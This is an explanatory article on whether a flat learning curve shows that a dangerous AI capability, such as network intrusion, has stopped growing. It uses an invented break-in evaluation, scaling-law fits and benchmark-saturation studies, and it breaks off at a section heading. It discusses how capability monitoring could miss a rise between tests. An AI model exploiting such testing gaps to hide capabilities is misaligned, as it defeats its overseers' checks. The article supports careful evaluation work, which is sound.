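# What a plateau in an AI training curve says about future dangerous capabilities

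## Learning curves and the argument from a plateau

A learning curve is a graph of how well a learner performs a task against the amount of practice, data or computing power used in learning it. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) traces such graphs back to studies of memory and telegraphy in the 1880s and 1890s; researchers have plotted them for machines since the 1950s. In artificial intelligence (AI), the curve often climbs steeply, then slows and goes flat. The flat part, where the measured score does not detectably improve, is called a plateau. The term describes only the shape of the graph, whatever its cause. The cause matters most when the score measures a skill that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Someone who sees that score go flat may infer that the skill has reached its limit and that frequent checks on it are no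 longer worthwhile.

The vertical axis can show several quantities. Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, so it falls as the model improves. Accuracy is the share of questions or tasks the model gets right. Reward is the score a model collects in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks many times and each update strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A rating, such as a chess player's Elo rating, summarises results against opponents. These quantities don't always move together. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 10% to 40% but a wrong answer is still more likely, its loss falls and its accuracy does not change.

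The horizontal axis of a learning curve may show training steps (successive updates to the model), compute (the amount of calculation used), or the release dates of different models. Novikov distinguishes curves plotted against the amount of data, the number of iterations and the total resources, and insists that describing a curve's shape means little until one names the axis. Whether a curve looks flat also depends on the axis. A score that gains one point with every doubling of compute makes a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis and a flattening curve on a linear one.

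The rest of this section uses an invented example. A developer is training a language model by reinforcement learning and, once a week, tests the latest saved version on 100 simulated break-ins. In each one, the model must steal a file from a small network guarded by a defending program, and the attempt counts as a success only if the model gets the file. The success rate climbs to 12% and then stays there for three months.

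### One run and many models

The invented curve comes from a single training run with a single recipe, meaning everything fixed in the run except its length (data, reward, algorithm, model size and settings). Most public graphs of AI progress show a different model at every point, usually trained with a different recipe. For example, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows average success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rising across different models from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. A developer whose run had stuck at 12% in early 2024 would have been near the frontier, but would have learned very little from that run about the following year's models.

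*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a small example of how a plateau can depend on the starting model. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on ten very small models that differed in their earlier training. For each run they estimated an asymptote, the value that a fitted curve approaches as compute grows without limit. The estimates ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for models with better earlier training. Someone who had seen only the run with the lowest estimate would have put the limit at about a quarter of the highest one. The models had just 20 million parameters, the only size whose runs levelled off within the researchers' budget, so the numbers don't carry over to large systems.

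The opposite mismatch is also possible: every run may climb well above zero while each new model finishes where the last one did. Some plateaus across models come from how the results are plotted. AISI plots the best result so far, a line that can only stay level or rise, so three flat months may mean that nobody released a better model in that time. Capabilities can also differ between checkpoints (saved versions) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

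### Dangerous capabilities and repeated testing

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names four areas: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats; cyberattack; harmful manipulation of people; and machine-learning research, which could advance AI faster than society can learn to manage it. For each area, Google defines critical capability levels, which are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause the harm by some foreseeable route. Capability monitoring means repeatedly testing models for dangerous capabilities during and after training. The tests range from automatically graded questions to mock attacks on networks and trials of how much a model helps a novice.

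The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Developers repeat the tests because they want warning. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first version of its framework, it promised to run its evaluations "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached". The gap between tests therefore has to be shorter than the time a model takes to go from harmless to dangerous, which depends on how fast the capability is growing. A plateau makes that time look long, so it can seem reasonable to test less often, especially since testing is expensive. In its mock network attacks, for example, AISI lets models use up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text).

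Developers already rely on this reasoning to some degree. Google carries out a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. For later versions it asks, among other things, whether the model shows "material increases in performance", and judges this partly from general benchmarks. A later version with flat benchmark scores can therefore skip a round of dangerous-capability testing, although Google may also run lighter versions of the specific tests. Other testing schedules are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that "typically" repeats evaluations as a model nears or completes training, and finds no interval stated in either compute or time.

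### The argument and its premises

Applied to the invented run, the full argument for testing less often goes like this.

1. The score has stopped rising, and is not merely slow or noisy. This fails if a real rise is smaller than the scatter between weekly results.
2. The score would rise if the capability rose. This fails if the tasks, the time limit or the scoring keep better attacks from counting.
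3. More of the same training will not raise the capability. This fails if the flat stretch comes before a late rise under the same recipe.
4. No change of recipe, tools or model will raise it soon. This fails if the developer fixes a fault in the training, equips the model with better software or starts again from a stronger model.
5. The dangerous capability does not grow apart from the measured one. This fails if the model improves at something harmful that the test leaves out, such as writing messages that trick employees into giving up passwords.

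Therefore the developer can test less often.

Each premise is sometimes true, but the argument needs all of them to be true together. If the doubts about each are independent, a developer who is 90% sure of each premise should be only 59% sure of them all. If one premise fails, the plateau no longer supports the conclusion, though this doesn't mean the model is dangerous.

Noise alone makes it harder than it looks to tell a plateau from slow improvement. With 100 fresh tasks a week and a true success rate of 12%, chance moves the score by about three points either way in a typical week. Two single results would have to differ by roughly ten points before we could be confident that the difference was real. Pooling three months of results reduces the noise considerably, but a slow climb can still look flat. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026)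 describes a slow climb of this kind, in which a language model worked through a series of training stages. The last five of its 75 completed stages took about 42% of the compute. Plotted against compute, the end of that run would look nearly level, yet the model was still completing stages when the budget ran out.

Small changes to a training recipe can raise the level at which a curve flattens. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted curves to the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. When they switched the model's last layer to a more precise number format, the estimated asymptote rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The switch reduced a mismatch between the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them. They state that their equation holds for a fixed model and fixed training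 data. Performance can also improve without further training. AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds (programs that let a model use tools and split up a task) raised average success on a software-engineering benchmark by almost 40% over the best model with a basic scaffold. That advantage has since shrunk.

The premise about other capabilities is the hardest to check, because no test covers everything. AISI says its narrow cyber tasks include only some of the skills relevant to real attacks. Bengio and colleagues add that specific abilities can appear abruptly while overall performance improves steadily, as when models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

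People do argue from plateaus in public, usually more loosely. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* asked whether AI had "just plateaued" and suggested that language models might have little improvement left in them. In a post that same week, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, cited the leading models' "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" as evidence against a runaway superintelligence. He granted that the models were improving and that the situation could change. His evidence bears on the distance between companies, which can stay small however fast they are all improving.

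The plateau reading turned out to be a poor forecast. The research group Epoch AI found dramatic improvement both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a period that includes the supposed plateau. Two later models exceeded that trend.

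### Four readings of the same flat line

Return to the 12%. At least four different situations would produce it.

The model may have hit a real ceiling, a level that it cannot pass under this recipe. The network may be too small, or the training data may contain nothing that would teach a better attack. Learning can also continue at a ceiling. Novikov analyzes a mathematical model in which a learner masters each kind of situation with some probability *w* when it comes up and forgets it with probability *u*. Performance then settles at *w*/(*w* + *u*), which is 12% if forgetting is a little over seven times as likely as mastering. It stays there however long the run lasts, even though the learner keeps replacing old tricks with new ones. A change of recipe that slowed the forgetting would raise this ceiling.

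The limit may instead lie in the test. Suppose that 12 of the 100 tasks take one easy step and the other 88 take ten consecutive steps that must all succeed. Over three months, the model's success rate on a single step rises from 30% to 50%. The expected number of long tasks solved rises from almost zero to only 0.09, so the score stays at 12%. At 90% per step, the model would solve about 31 of the long tasks. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete training for a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows smoothly, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero and then rises sharply. The 88 tasks could also be broken, so that nobody could solve them. Benchmarks can also saturate, meaning that scores get too close to the maximum to rise much further, but that would be an odd explanation at 12% unless the other tasks were impossible.

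The opponents may also be improving. The score depends on the defending program as much as on the attacker, and the developer may be retraining that program every week on the latest attacks. Suppose the chance of a successful break-in is 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*)), where *a* is the attacker's skill and *d* is the defender's. Chess ratings use a similar formula. A success rate of 12% means that the defender is ahead by 2 units. If both sides gain 3 units over the three months, the gap and the score stay the same, but the attacker would now succeed 73% of the time against the defences of three months earlier. AISI's mock networks have so far been undefended, so its results don't have this problem, but the institute is adding active defences to make the networks more realistic.

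Finally, the run may be heading for a delayed transition, a rapid rise after a long plateau with no change in the recipe at that point. The model might be getting its 12% from memorised tricks while a more general method of attack forms inside it, still too weak to affect what it does. In psychology, "plateau" originally meant something like this. In 1899 William Bryan and Noble Harter measured telegraph operators whose speed stopped improving for a time. They thought the operators were moving during that time from hearing letters to hearing words and then phrases. The best-known case in neural networks is grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data learns to generalise much later. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022) distinguishes a curve's final plateau from intermediate ones, but the distinction depends on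 what comes afterwards, which the developer cannot see at the end of month three.

More careful curve-fitting will not distinguish the four situations, because the weekly scores are identical in all of them. There is also no standard shape to compare the scores with. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews learning curves and finds them "surprisingly diverse", with no universal model that fits them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity in public benchmarks. When the top models have indistinguishable scores well short of the maximum, the cause may be a limit of the models, noise, an insensitive test or flawed questions, and the scores alone rarely show which.

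The choice of reading matters if, for example, the developer goes from weekly tests to quarterly ones. If the plateau is a real ceiling and the training recipe doesn't change, the developer misses nothing. If the plateau reflects improving opponents, the developer may release a model that scores 12% in the laboratory when most real networks have older, weaker defences. And if a delayed transition starts the day after a test, the model could have its new skill for almost three months before anyone measures it.

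## Real ceilings, and whether a curve can reveal one

The developer can call the invented run's 12% a ceiling only if two of the argument's premises hold: the score has stopped rising, and more of the same training will not raise it. Careful measurement can show whether the score is still rising, though it will miss gains below some size. It is harder to know what further training would do, because nobody has done that training yet.

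### Flat or merely slow

A language model's loss often falls along a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form, which with *b* as a constant is

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *b* × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *C* is compute, *L*∞ is a floor, and the exponent *α* sets how fast the loss approaches it. The reducible loss is the part above the floor. The exponent is small in many language-model experiments, so large increases in compute can bring only modest reductions in loss.

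Suppose *α* is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by 3.4%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. On a linear axis running from 1 to 100 units of compute, the reducible loss falls from 1.00 to 0.89 over the first tenth of the axis and from 0.89 to 0.79 over the rest. The right-hand end of the curve looks level, but each tenfold increase in compute still cuts the reducible loss by the same proportion.

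Logarithmic axes would show the steady progress only if we first subtracted the floor, and nobody knows where the floor is. A high floor with a large exponent can produce nearly the same curve, over the range tested, as a low floor with a small exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports this problem in pretraining, where the fitted exponent depended on how high a floor the fit allowed. The same losses could therefore come from a run that is close to its floor or from one that can still improve a lot.

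Test scores add sampling noise to this slowness, as in the invented run's weekly results. Even if the test is doubled to 200 fresh questions, with a true success rate near 50%, two results must differ by about 10 points to meet the usual 95% standard. A real gain of 10 points would fall short of that standard about half the time, and a gain would have to be about 14 points to meet it four times out of five. If the score rises by three points with every doubling of compute, compute has to grow about tenfold before the run's first and last results are likely to differ by 10 points.

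Asking the same 200 questions each time helps, because hard questions tend to stay hard. If a fifth of the answers change between tests, in either direction, the threshold drops from 10 points to about 6. But detecting a gain of only two points four times out of five would take almost 10,000 fresh questions per test. Anyone who claims that a curve is flat should therefore report the largest rise compatible with the data. For example, two scores of exactly 50% on 200 fresh questions are compatible with a true rise of nearly 10 points.

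### Ceilings of the task and of the network

A ceiling is easiest to recognise when someone knows the best possible result. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied such a case, the game of Hex, in which two players compete to connect their own two sides of a board. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, in which a network improves by playing against itself with the help of a search through possible moves. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and the networks from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, played them against one another in about 700 million matches and converted the results to Elo ratings, with perfect play fixed at zero.

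On every board, the best rating for a given amount of compute stayed flat at the level of random play, then climbed as compute increased, then flattened again at zero. During the climb, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. The plateau at zero is a ceiling set by the task, because the best agents had matched MoHex's perfect play, which no amount of compute or ingenuity can beat.

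The plateau at the bottom is not a ceiling, because more of the same training would end it. The compute that agents needed to improve on random play grew about fourfold with each step in board size, so it was roughly 4,000 times larger on the 9 × 9 board than on the 3 × 3 board. A researcher with a small budget would have seen only a flat line on the 9 × 9 board.

Each individual network also improved along a rough S-shape up to a plateau, and small networks stopped short of perfect play. Jones held most other settings constant, so these plateaus look like ceilings of the model, meaning the network was too small to play better however long it trained. The evidence is a little weaker than for the ceiling of the task, since Jones did not try other algorithms on the smallest networks. The ratings also depended on search. Jones normally let the agents search 64 positions per move, and larger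 searches raised a trained network's rating substantially without further training. Increasing training compute tenfold improved play about as much as increasing search 15-fold.

The developer in the invented example has no equivalent of MoHex. Nobody knows how many of the 100 simulated break-ins a perfect attacker would complete, so we can't tell how far 12% is below the task's ceiling.

### Ceilings of the training recipe

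For language models, the most extensive evidence comes from Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor) comparing reinforcement-learning recipes. They combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL. Every 100 training steps, they gave the model 1,000 mathematics problems that they had held out from training, let it try each one 16 times, and recorded the average success rate. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

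*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*Cmid*/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the starting success rate and *A* is the asymptote. *Cmid* is the compute at which the run has made half its eventual gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises. Once *C* is much larger than *Cmid*, the denominator is close to 1 and the curve flattens at *A*.

Different recipes flattened at different heights. Three repeats of the same recipe gave asymptotes that varied by at most 0.015 either way, so the researchers treated 0.02 as the margin of error. Several changes had effects larger than that:

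| Run | Fitted asymptote *A* | *Cmid* (GPU-hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Same, with longer answers allowed | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Same, with a larger batch per update | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| ScaleRL on a larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Allowing longer answers and using larger batches both raised the asymptote but made the run take more than four times as long to get halfway. Anyone who compared the runs early would have rejected both changes. Many other settings, such as how to average the loss over answers, mainly affected speed.

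To check their extrapolations, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the early part of a run and then let training continue. They extrapolated from the first 8,000 GPU-hours to 16,000, from 50,000 to 100,000 for the largest run, and from 16,000 to 45,000 for Scout. In each case the later results fell close to the predicted curve. This is good evidence that noise did not cause the flattening.

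The fitted curve is weaker evidence about what would happen with much more compute. According to the fitted values, the largest run had already made about 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so its second half tested a prediction of very little further gain. The fitting procedure also considered only asymptotes between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have returned a higher one.

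The formula can fail in other ways too. Khatri and colleagues left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours of most runs, partly because the less stable recipes often plateaued prematurely there. Some recipes broke down later. In one widely used recipe, training became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more answers hit the length limit and were useless for learning. At one batch size, performance typically fell once 10–15% of answers were cut off, and did not recover without intervention. A sigmoid with *A* above *R*₀ can only rise, so it cannot describe a run whose performance falls. The stall came from a setting that the researchers could change.

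An asymptote also depends on the test used to measure it. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while scores on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems were still rising.

### Asymptotes that the data cannot fix

Khatri and colleagues could estimate the asymptote, *A*, because their training curves had already started to flatten. While a curve is still climbing steeply, its asymptote can be almost impossible to estimate. For example, two runs might both start at zero and have *B* = 1, but one has *A* = 0.6 and *Cmid* = 1, and the other has *A* = 0.9 and *Cmid* = 1.6, with *Cmid* in arbitrary units of compute.

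| Compute *C* | Score if *A* = 0.6 | Score if *A* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| 0.2 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.4 | 17.1% | 18.0% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 34.6% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 77.6% |

Up to *C* = 0.4, the curves are never more than a point apart, which is far less than the noise in a 200-question test. Even at *C* = 1, they would be hard to tell apart with such a test. This is because the score is approximately *C* × *A*/*Cmid* when *C* is small, so early data give a good estimate of the ratio of *A* to *Cmid*, which is 0.60 in one run and 0.56 in the other, but hardly any information about *A* itself.

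The same problem arises with trends across models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that this AI-testing organisation updates as new systems appear, tracks the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an AI agent has an even chance of completing. METR fits an exponential curve to the trend rather than a logistic curve, which begins like an exponential and then levels off. It does this because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing, and because small differences in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes" when only the left-hand side of a logistic curve is available.

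The choice of formula can matter as much as the amount of data. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their largest run, and it predicted an eventual success rate of 100%. When they left out a little more of the early data, the prediction fell to 74%. A sigmoid predicted 64.5% both times, and the actual curve flattened at about 65%.

The sigmoid isn't always the better choice. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once on mathematics alone and once with 5,000 coding problems added. They fitted each run with both a sigmoid and a line with no ceiling, which was straight against the logarithm of compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight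 line, while the mixed run bent and followed the sigmoid more closely on its average score and several individual benchmarks. The quality of the fits at step 200 was of little use in predicting this difference.

Other papers have reached similar conclusions. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used straight lines for its main analysis because most of its runs were too short to identify a ceiling. *EdgeBench* (2026) found that several S-shaped curves fitted its data almost equally well, and chose one because its equation matched the researchers' account of how learning proceeds. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), randomly dropping half the data changed the fitted asymptote by only 1.1%, but the researchers still called true asymptotes "unobservable" and declined to use the fit as a substitute for longer runs. That caution is sensible because the formula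 itself is in doubt, and a stable fit shows only that the estimate is precise if the formula is right.

The unit of measurement affects how predictable a curve looks. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents in two video games and fitted trends to the small runs. Trends in average reward extrapolated poorly. Trends in Elo rating, which was based on which of two agents scored higher on the same levels, extrapolated much better. At 100 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, the predicted Elo was about 80 points too high in each game.

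A smooth overall trend can also hide local reversals. In Craftax, one of the two games, a smaller network temporarily overtook a larger one as training budgets grew. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents were giving up fighting, a skill they had already learned, as they discovered how to enter a dungeon. The researchers doubt that scaling laws exist for every reinforcement-learning environment.

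*A* is easy to estimate once a curve has gone flat, but only because the formula allows a single rise. Suppose the true curve is the sum of two sigmoids, one centered at *C* = 1 and a steep one centered at *C* = 1,000. At *C* = 50 the curve would appear to have finished rising, and the fit would give a precise estimate of *A* that was too low because it left out the second rise.

### Whether the base model sets the limit

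Researchers could also look for the ceiling outside the curve. Reinforcement learning on language models starts from a base model already trained on a large body of text. If reinforcement learning can only make the base model's existing solutions more frequent, researchers could estimate the limit in advance by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. They would measure pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is 92%.

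*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. It compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

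A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On one benchmark, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. They also found that the base model was quite likely to produce the trained model's solutions, and that it could solve nearly all the problems the trained model could.

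Later studies found the same pattern on a smaller scale. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model when to reason forwards and when to reason backwards, but only if earlier fine-tuning had shown it both methods.

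A simple mechanism could produce such a limit. Common algorithms compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the ones that scored above the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every attempt fails, none scores above the average and the problem provides no signal. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training samples 16 attempts at a time, only about one group in 63 will contain a success. Training can then stall with many problems unsolved because the model almost never produces a solution to reinforce.

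The opposing evidence comes mostly from longer training and more controlled tasks. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier study, ProRL, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities after about 2,000 training steps on a mix of reasoning tasks. The study used 16,000 GPU-hours.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial task in which they could check every step. A small model learned rules for replacing strings of symbols with shorter ones, and then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that each combined several rules,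 and these overtook single-rule steps only after about 12,500 training iterations.

The experiment also included a ceiling set by the training method. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts produced faster improvement at first, then a plateau. Reinforcement learning, with the same problems and the same reward, kept improving the model. The researchers attribute the difference to the failed attempts. Imitation discards them, so the model learns any invalid steps that appear in its successes. Reinforcement learning uses them to discourage steps that are more common in failures.

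How far this refutes Yue and colleagues depends on what counts as new. The problems were hard because the ordinary solution didn't fit into 256 tokens, and the base model already knew the individual rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning needed those ingredients. When they changed the earlier training so that the model rarely saw several reductions in a row, the shortcuts never reliably appeared. But they reproduced the main result in Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts, whereas its starting version rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts.

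Other results are mixed, so a universal rule is unlikely. Cheng and colleagues most often found that pass@1 rose while pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On a planning task called BoxNet, though, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a coding benchmark. In chess, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that pass@16 stayed almost flat for larger models, although on hard puzzles training could bring out correct moves that had been nearly absent.

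Part of the disagreement is about words. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Pass@*k* can therefore show that a solution is rare but cannot rule it out. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that changing how often existing strategies are used can either widen or narrow the range of problems solved within a fixed number of attempts. Pass@1024 can therefore rise without a new strategy, and a fall does not show that training can never produce one.

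The dispute matters less for interpreting a plateau than it first appears, because even if Yue and colleagues are right, the limit they describe is well above most flat curves. All six reinforcement-learning algorithms they tested left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. An attacker who can retry easily and see whether an attack worked may be able to close much of that gap without further training.

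The limit also applies only to ordinary reinforcement learning, and a small change to the training can raise it. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions could solve problems beyond its base model's range. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues trained a model on a teacher's solutions to only 20 problems near the edge of its ability, then resumed reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points.

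### What would justify calling a plateau a ceiling

A flat curve by itself shows only that the score rose by no more than a certain amount over a certain range of compute. The further evidence a developer needs depends on which ceiling they are asking about.

To show that a plateau is the task's ceiling, a developer needs a known optimum, as in Hex, or a proof that no better result is possible. If the plateau is the model's ceiling, larger networks trained the same way should pass it, and the small network should stay there even with longer training or other algorithms.

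A ceiling of the recipe takes more work to establish. Several runs with different random starts should flatten at the same height. The developer should also predict the rest of the curve before continuing the run, then continue to a large multiple of the compute at which the plateau began, because a slow climb that follows a power law or a logarithmic trend may barely show over a doubling. Finding the cause also helps. If the model fails every attempt at nearly all the remaining training problems, the developer can supply a few worked solutions. If learning then restarts, that would confirm that the recipe had been the obstacle.

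ScaleRL meets much of this standard, with its repeated runs and successful predictions. Its ceiling of about 0.61 was real enough for that model, those settings and that kind of mathematics problem, but longer answers, larger batches and a bigger model each raised it.

The invented run falls well short. Its thirteen weekly tests include 1,300 attempted break-ins. Even if the average is the same in both halves of the plateau, the true success rate could still have risen by about 3.5 points, which is a lot when the score is 12%. The range of compute is also narrow. If the climb to 12% took one month and the developer uses compute at a steady rate, three flat months have only quadrupled the total, and reaching ten times would take another six. An easier check is to count, from the training logs, how many of the networks that the model fails to break into have ever produced a success to learn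 from.

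## Benchmarks whose top scores no longer separate models

The argument for testing less often also assumes that the score would rise if the capability rose. This assumption can fail near the top of a scale, where the score has little room to rise. Suppose the invented developer's model had levelled off at 97 successful break-ins out of 100, instead of 12. However much better it became at attacking networks, its score could rise by only three points, and chance alone would move it by nearly two points in a typical week.

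Many well-known AI benchmarks now do little or nothing to separate the top-scoring models. These include tests that developers had used to show that a model was not yet dangerous.

### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are so close that noise could explain the differences, and are also near the maximum possible score. If the scores are that close but not near the maximum, the benchmark is stagnated.

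Stagnation leaves room for higher scores. If the five best models all score about 40%, a better model could gain up to 60 points, and the benchmark may start separating models again. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles on which scores stagnated until a new kind of model arrived. A saturated test, such as the break-in test at 97 out of 100, has almost no room left.

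These definitions don't depend on human performance. A benchmark can still rank models reliably when they all beat the human score, and models' scores can be too close together to rank even when they are well below it.

### An index of saturation

To compare benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues compute a saturation index between 0 and 1. It uses the best score (*s*₁), the fifth-best score (*s*₅) and the number of questions (*n*). They first shrink *n* to an effective number of questions, *n*eff = *n*^*α*. By default *α* is 0.5, which gives the square root of *n*. They then estimate the noise in the gap between the two scores (SE), divide the gap by the noise, and convert the result into the index *S*:

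SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*eff]

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

*S* = e^(−*R*²)

Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 89% on a test with 10,000 questions. The effective number of questions is 100, so SE = √[(0.0736 + 0.0979)/100] = 0.041, or about 4 points. The 3-point gap is 0.72 times the standard error, and the index is e^(−0.52), or 0.59. The researchers call saturation moderate for values from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

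The result depends heavily on *α*:

| *α* | Effective questions | Noise in the gap | *R* | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 41 points | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 (default) | 100 | 4.1 points | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.41 points | 7.2 | about 10⁻²³ |

The same leaderboard can therefore be rated very highly saturated or hardly saturated. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and counting every question would make the largest ones almost never look saturated. The discount also allows for some noise that extra questions don't remove, such as differences in how leaderboards run the same test. But if the 10,000 questions are independent and all five models took the test under the same conditions, the gap is seven times the noise, and the test easily separates the first model from the fifth despite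 its index of 0.59.

Raising *α* from 0.5 to 1 barely changed the ranking of benchmarks (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for establishing that the top scores on any one of them no longer separate models.

The index also ignores how high the scores are. Subtracting both scores from 100% leaves it unchanged, so a best score of 11% and a fifth-best of 8% would also give 0.59. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the benchmark's ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. They acknowledge that a high index can reflect stagnation. Checking whether a test has room for higher scores requires looking at the scores themselves.

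### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They found candidates in widely cited papers and in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A team of 23 researchers then recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties. Of the 60, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 at 0.9 or above. Some of the 29 may have stagnated rather than saturated. Counting every question could have lowered the count of 29 but not raised it.

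Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, with 55% of those more than five years old having a high index, compared with 43% of those released in the past two years. That difference could be due to chance, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in an analysis that accounted for the other properties. The researchers suspect that developers' repeated efforts to do well on a fixed test bring the top scores closer together. Models may also have become too capable for questions written for weaker ones, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

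The other consistent predictor was the number of questions. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. If the test in the example had 160,000 questions instead of 10,000, with the same scores, the index would fall from 0.59 to 0.12.

Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, and Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on privacy to prevent saturation. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. Private questions also make a high score easier to believe, even if all the top models have one, because models are less likely to have memorised the answers.

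### Errors in the answer key

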